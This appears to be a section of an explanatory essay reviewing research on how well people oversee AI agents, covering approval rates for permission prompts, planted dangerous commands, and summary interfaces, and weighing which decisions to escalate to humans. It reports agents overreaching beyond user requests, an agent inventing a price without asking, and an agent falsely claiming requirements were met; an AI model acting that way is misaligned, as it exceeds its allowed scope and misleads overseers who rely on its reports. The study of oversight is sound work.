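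Dissanayake and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught the defect. Some of that difference may come from hindsight, because finding a defect gives people good reason to think they were thorough. Participants with higher ratings did not check more than those with lower ratings, so a bank could not identify its most careful officers by asking them how careful they are.

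Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%). They may have been reading or thinking. A bank that judged its officers' attention by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore give its best checkers the lowest ratings.

Eye tracking showed that participants' eyes stopped on fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other made about seven more stops per minute on the task they got right. After the researchers accounted for time on the task and other differences, the relationship between eye stops and fixing defects was too uncertain to be useful.

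Heart and breathing data from a watch did not reliably differ between types of task, or between defects that people caught and those they missed. The pulse sensor in the eye-tracking glasses was too noisy to use. These results don't rule out a bodily sign of careful checking, because averages over a whole task could hide a brief change at the moment someone became suspicious. But they do suggest that employers can't yet use a smartwatch to tell who is paying attention.

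### After a visible failure

Several interviewees said an obvious mistake had made them pay attention again. One found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it".

In the experiment, this effect seemed to wear off very quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they did one task with correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more alert and that a single success relaxed them. They call the evidence suggestive because the 11 tasks came from only six people.

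Fading alertness also doesn't fit the numbers very well. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a set of three tasks, participants fixed 39%. If the effect of a failure had simply worn off, success should have returned to about that level instead of falling to 9%. The six people may have been weaker at finding defects, or unlucky. (The paper's overall figures also imply 14 successes after a visible failure, while these two groups add up to 13.)

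Feedback may have helped participants for longer. After three tasks, the researchers showed them which of their solutions were right. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. One participant said that the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice could also have contributed, since participants had already done one set of tasks. At work, such feedback may come so late that people hardly remember what they checked.

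### What a high approval rate can show

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before taking an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task.

A 97% approval rate isn't enough to establish that many people approve commands without reading them. Anthropic treats it as a sign that they do, and it may well be right. Suppose ten of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. One reviewer reads every command and rejects all ten, plus 20 safe ones out of caution. Another reads none and rejects 30 at random, so both approve 97%.

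| | Reads every command | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Commands approved | 970 | 970 |
| Dangerous commands rejected, out of 10 | 10 | 0.3 on average |
| Safe commands rejected, out of 990 | 20 | 29.7 on average |

Both approve 97% of commands. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and someone who approved 97% would be rejecting too many safe ones.

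The comparison with plans has the same problem. A person can reject a plan because it is too complicated, because it misunderstands the task or because they have changed their mind, while a routine command to list files gives them little to object to. The 39% is evidence that people push back when they disagree with what they see, but not that they read plans more carefully than commands.

A better test is to show people a command that they clearly ought to reject. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared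 after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in this result. It published the figures when it announced that Claude Code would by default use an automated check instead of asking people to approve each action, and evidence that people review poorly makes that decision look better. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts wear people down but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

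The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% catch rate is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing, but a poor estimate of how often developers do this with their own files.

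The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but it may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who approve everything quickly get through more of them. If the dangerous command appeared at a random point for each tester, and everyone saw the same number of prompts, then differences in who reached 50 prompts could not explain the fall.

### People who rejected more

People caught far more in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions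 the task required.

Overreach was common in Yan's study and dangerous commands were rare in Anthropic's test, so the contrast is what one would expect if people overlook rare problems. But other differences between the studies could matter as much. Yan's participants read descriptions in ordinary language and saw only 18 prompts. The problems were also less clear-cut. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to call, but many travellers would welcome that, so it seems harsh to count letting it do so as a monitoring error.

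People who do one kind of check carefully don't necessarily do others carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

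This matters because some of an agent's actions, such as deleting a database or reading a file of passwords, don't show up in the code it writes. However, the survey asked about seven types of action, and the 61% includes developers who often approved only one type without close review. For individual types, the share of all developers who did this ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

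Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues point out that heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, but other differences between the groups could still explain it. The answers are also self-reported, and people who know more about the risks may be more willing to admit to careless habits.

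### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Usage records avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

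Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users target their monitoring better because they have learned when to pay attention.

The other possibility is that experienced users monitor less, even though they interrupt more often. Users who are asked to approve every step can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt, which does not count as an interruption, but once they turn the prompts off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people stepped in less often overall.

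Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person already had enough help. If these shares also hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply information or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

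The company also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more guidance. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the change may just be people finding the setting they prefer. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

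Evidence from other studies points slightly towards weaker monitoring. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated by reviewing actions more closely or using more safeguards. These developers tended to approve actions without close review more often. In the Python experiment, frequent users of agents were no better at catching silent defects. Neither result comes from the people in Anthropic's data, though, and a developer who approves harmless actions without looking may be saving attention for the dangerous ones.

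Researchers could test whether new or experienced users are better at catching errors by planting harmless errors in both groups' work and comparing how many each group catches. More usage records of the same kind wouldn't answer this question, because those records don't include how many errors there were to catch.

### A clearer record of the agent's work

People might catch more errors if they could see more easily what an agent had done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each. The participants all worked at a large technology company and had used agents before. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

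In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once, as they might at work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Six times, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. Another participant decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

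Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three summaries of it. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The table shows how well people did when the agent's answer was wrong.

| Summary | Wrong answers that people judged correctly | Average time |
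|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 294 s |
| Checklist | 65% | 542 s |

The tasks differed between designs, so they may explain some of the gap. People's own explanations are more revealing. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. If the listed steps are sensible, people can miss that the agent carried one out badly, and a flowchart makes the list especially prominent.

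For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and added a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross to each requirement. Twelve new people judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
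| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface than with the original, although with so few participants the true effect could be zero. They were also slightly more accurate, by two judgments out of 48. Calculations from the published averages show that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, of which people rejected two with the original interface and none with the new one.

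The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, people were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubts gave some warning. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

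Eleven missed errors per interface are too few to support a firm conclusion about confidence, and the estimated effect ranges from almost nothing to very large. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Still, people who liked the new design and worked faster with it missed as many errors as before, so a company that tested it by asking users for their opinion would have considered it a success.

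### Which decisions to bring to a person

If people can't check everything well, someone has to choose what to show them. One sensible approach is to show them decisions that depend on something they know and the AI doesn't. For example, the aquarium offers cheaper tickets to residents of Washington state, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed. Any of them could have immediately told the agent where the family lived, which it could not have found out by doing more work.

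Developers seem to want this kind of question. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted the agent to stop when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Their most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%); only 34% cited a risky command it was about to run.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that users make around 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). These figures are approximate because a model classified the decisions by reading the transcripts.

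*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how some products ask people to approve a plan instead of each step. This makes good use of what people know about their own goals, but it can't catch an error that happens later. The plan to look up the child's ticket price was sound, but when the agent couldn't find the price, it made one up instead of asking the user.

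Another criterion is whether anyone can undo the action. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. That estimate also comes from a model's reading of the records. A person who approved only irreversible actions would see about one action in 125, but a reversible mistake among the rest can still cause harm if nobody notices it for a month.

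The person also has to be able to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 problem reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Most of these involved people who had turned approvals off, but in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a prompt may show a short command to run a setup script without showing that the script deletes files, so even a careful reader would not learn about the deletion from the prompt.

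Showing people fewer prompts should help if it makes them more attentive. Suppose an agent at the bank takes 500 actions a day, five of them harmful, and an officer who must approve all 500 catches 10% of the harmful ones, an average of 0.5 a day. If a filter passed on only 25 actions, including four of the harmful ones, and the officer's catch rate rose to 50%, the officer would catch two a day. But if the rate stayed at 10%, the average would fall to 0.4 a day because the officer would never see the harmful action that the filter missed.

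Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people pay more attention when they have fewer actions to review. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. Although most of these prompts deserved a refusal, people blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than those who had to review all 18 actions. The simulated day took only a few minutes, so there was little fatigue to relieve. Filtering might help more over a full working day.

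A third group set rules in advance for whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or make the assistant ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach the assistant asked them about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who had to review every action. Yan assigned some of the group's members later, without randomisation, so the groups may have differed from the start. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups.

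The agent can also decide when to ask. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on those complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent can't ask about a mistake it doesn't suspect, so if it confidently ignores refunds, it won't stop to mention them.

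Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously", so that people don't have to search for faults. The bank could do this for some errors by having its software compare the income on each application with the payslips and hold any loan where they disagree. The officer would then see a specific discrepancy instead of 200 plausible files. But the loans that pass would look safer than before, and the officer might stop checking them for problems unrelated to income.
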